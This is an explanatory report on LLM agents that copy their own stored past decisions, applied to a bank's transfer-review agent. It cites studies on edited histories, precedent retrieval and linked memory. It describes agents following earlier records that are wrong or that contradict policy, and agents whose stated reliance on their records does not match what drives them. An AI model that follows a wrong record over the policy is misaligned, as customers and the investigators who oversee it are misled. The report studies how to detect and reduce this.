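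When the researchers edited the history to show that the agent had skipped the first file, it became more likely to skip the second. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the earlier decision's effect. If the bank's agent copies its past decisions in the same way, stating the decisive fact plainly may help it apply the policy.

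In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' stored records in other ways. They emptied the records but kept the headings, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. Agents usually did worse when their detailed records changed, but often did about as well when meaningless symbols replaced their short summaries. The researchers measured only overall success, which can hide flips in individual decisions.

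**Borderline cases.** When the policy gives a clear answer and the record is correct, copying the record and applying the policy lead to the same decision. Borderline transfers reveal copying better, and the bank can find them by running each transfer several times without retrieval and looking for mixed decisions. Four runs aren't enough to be sure that a transfer is borderline, because one that the agent flags 95% of the time still has a 19% chance of getting mixed decisions. The bank should measure the flag rate again with new runs, and should also include some clear transfers because of Luna's results.

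The bank should report cases where the policy leaves the decision open separately from cases where the policy contradicts the record. Following the record can be right in the first kind of case but is wrong in the second.

### The case for retrieval

Precedents can convey an institution's practice better than its written rules do. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Case Law Grounding*, using comments that Reddit moderators had kept or removed and ratings of how toxic a post was. For each new case, the software retrieved 15 similar past cases. A person or a language model marked which ones applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the answer.

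In four of five groups, language models were 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with written rules, and people were 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate. The fifth group showed no significant difference. In the four groups where people improved, they improved only when the precedents were binding. When they saw the same precedents but could decide freely, they were no more accurate than with rules.

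The study counted an answer as right if it matched what the moderators had done or the group's average rating of the post. That standard favors precedents from the same source. The results show that precedents help a newcomer decide as the group does, but not that the group's decisions were good. A bank wants that kind of agreement if its investigators judge well and its written policy is vague.

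Precedents can also help when a rule fixes the answer. Yao and colleagues included 44 such cases in the test of re-deciding stored cases. DeepSeek got 89.4% of them right without precedents and 94.7% with precedents, even though a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong. It got 96.2% right when it saw the precedents without their decisions, so it may have gained more from reading similar facts than from the decisions.

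Lee and colleagues found that memory works better when an agent can check where a lesson came from. Of 355 failures on tasks that their agent had always solved without memory, an AI judge traced 52% to a stored item that the agent had followed. They then linked each lesson to the full record of the task behind it, so that the agent could look up the details. The agent's average benchmark score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the linked lessons. With the links, it failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved, compared with 9.7% in plain reruns. The bank could link each precedent to the investigator's findings and the policy in force at the time, so that the agent can check whether the old decision was right and still applies.
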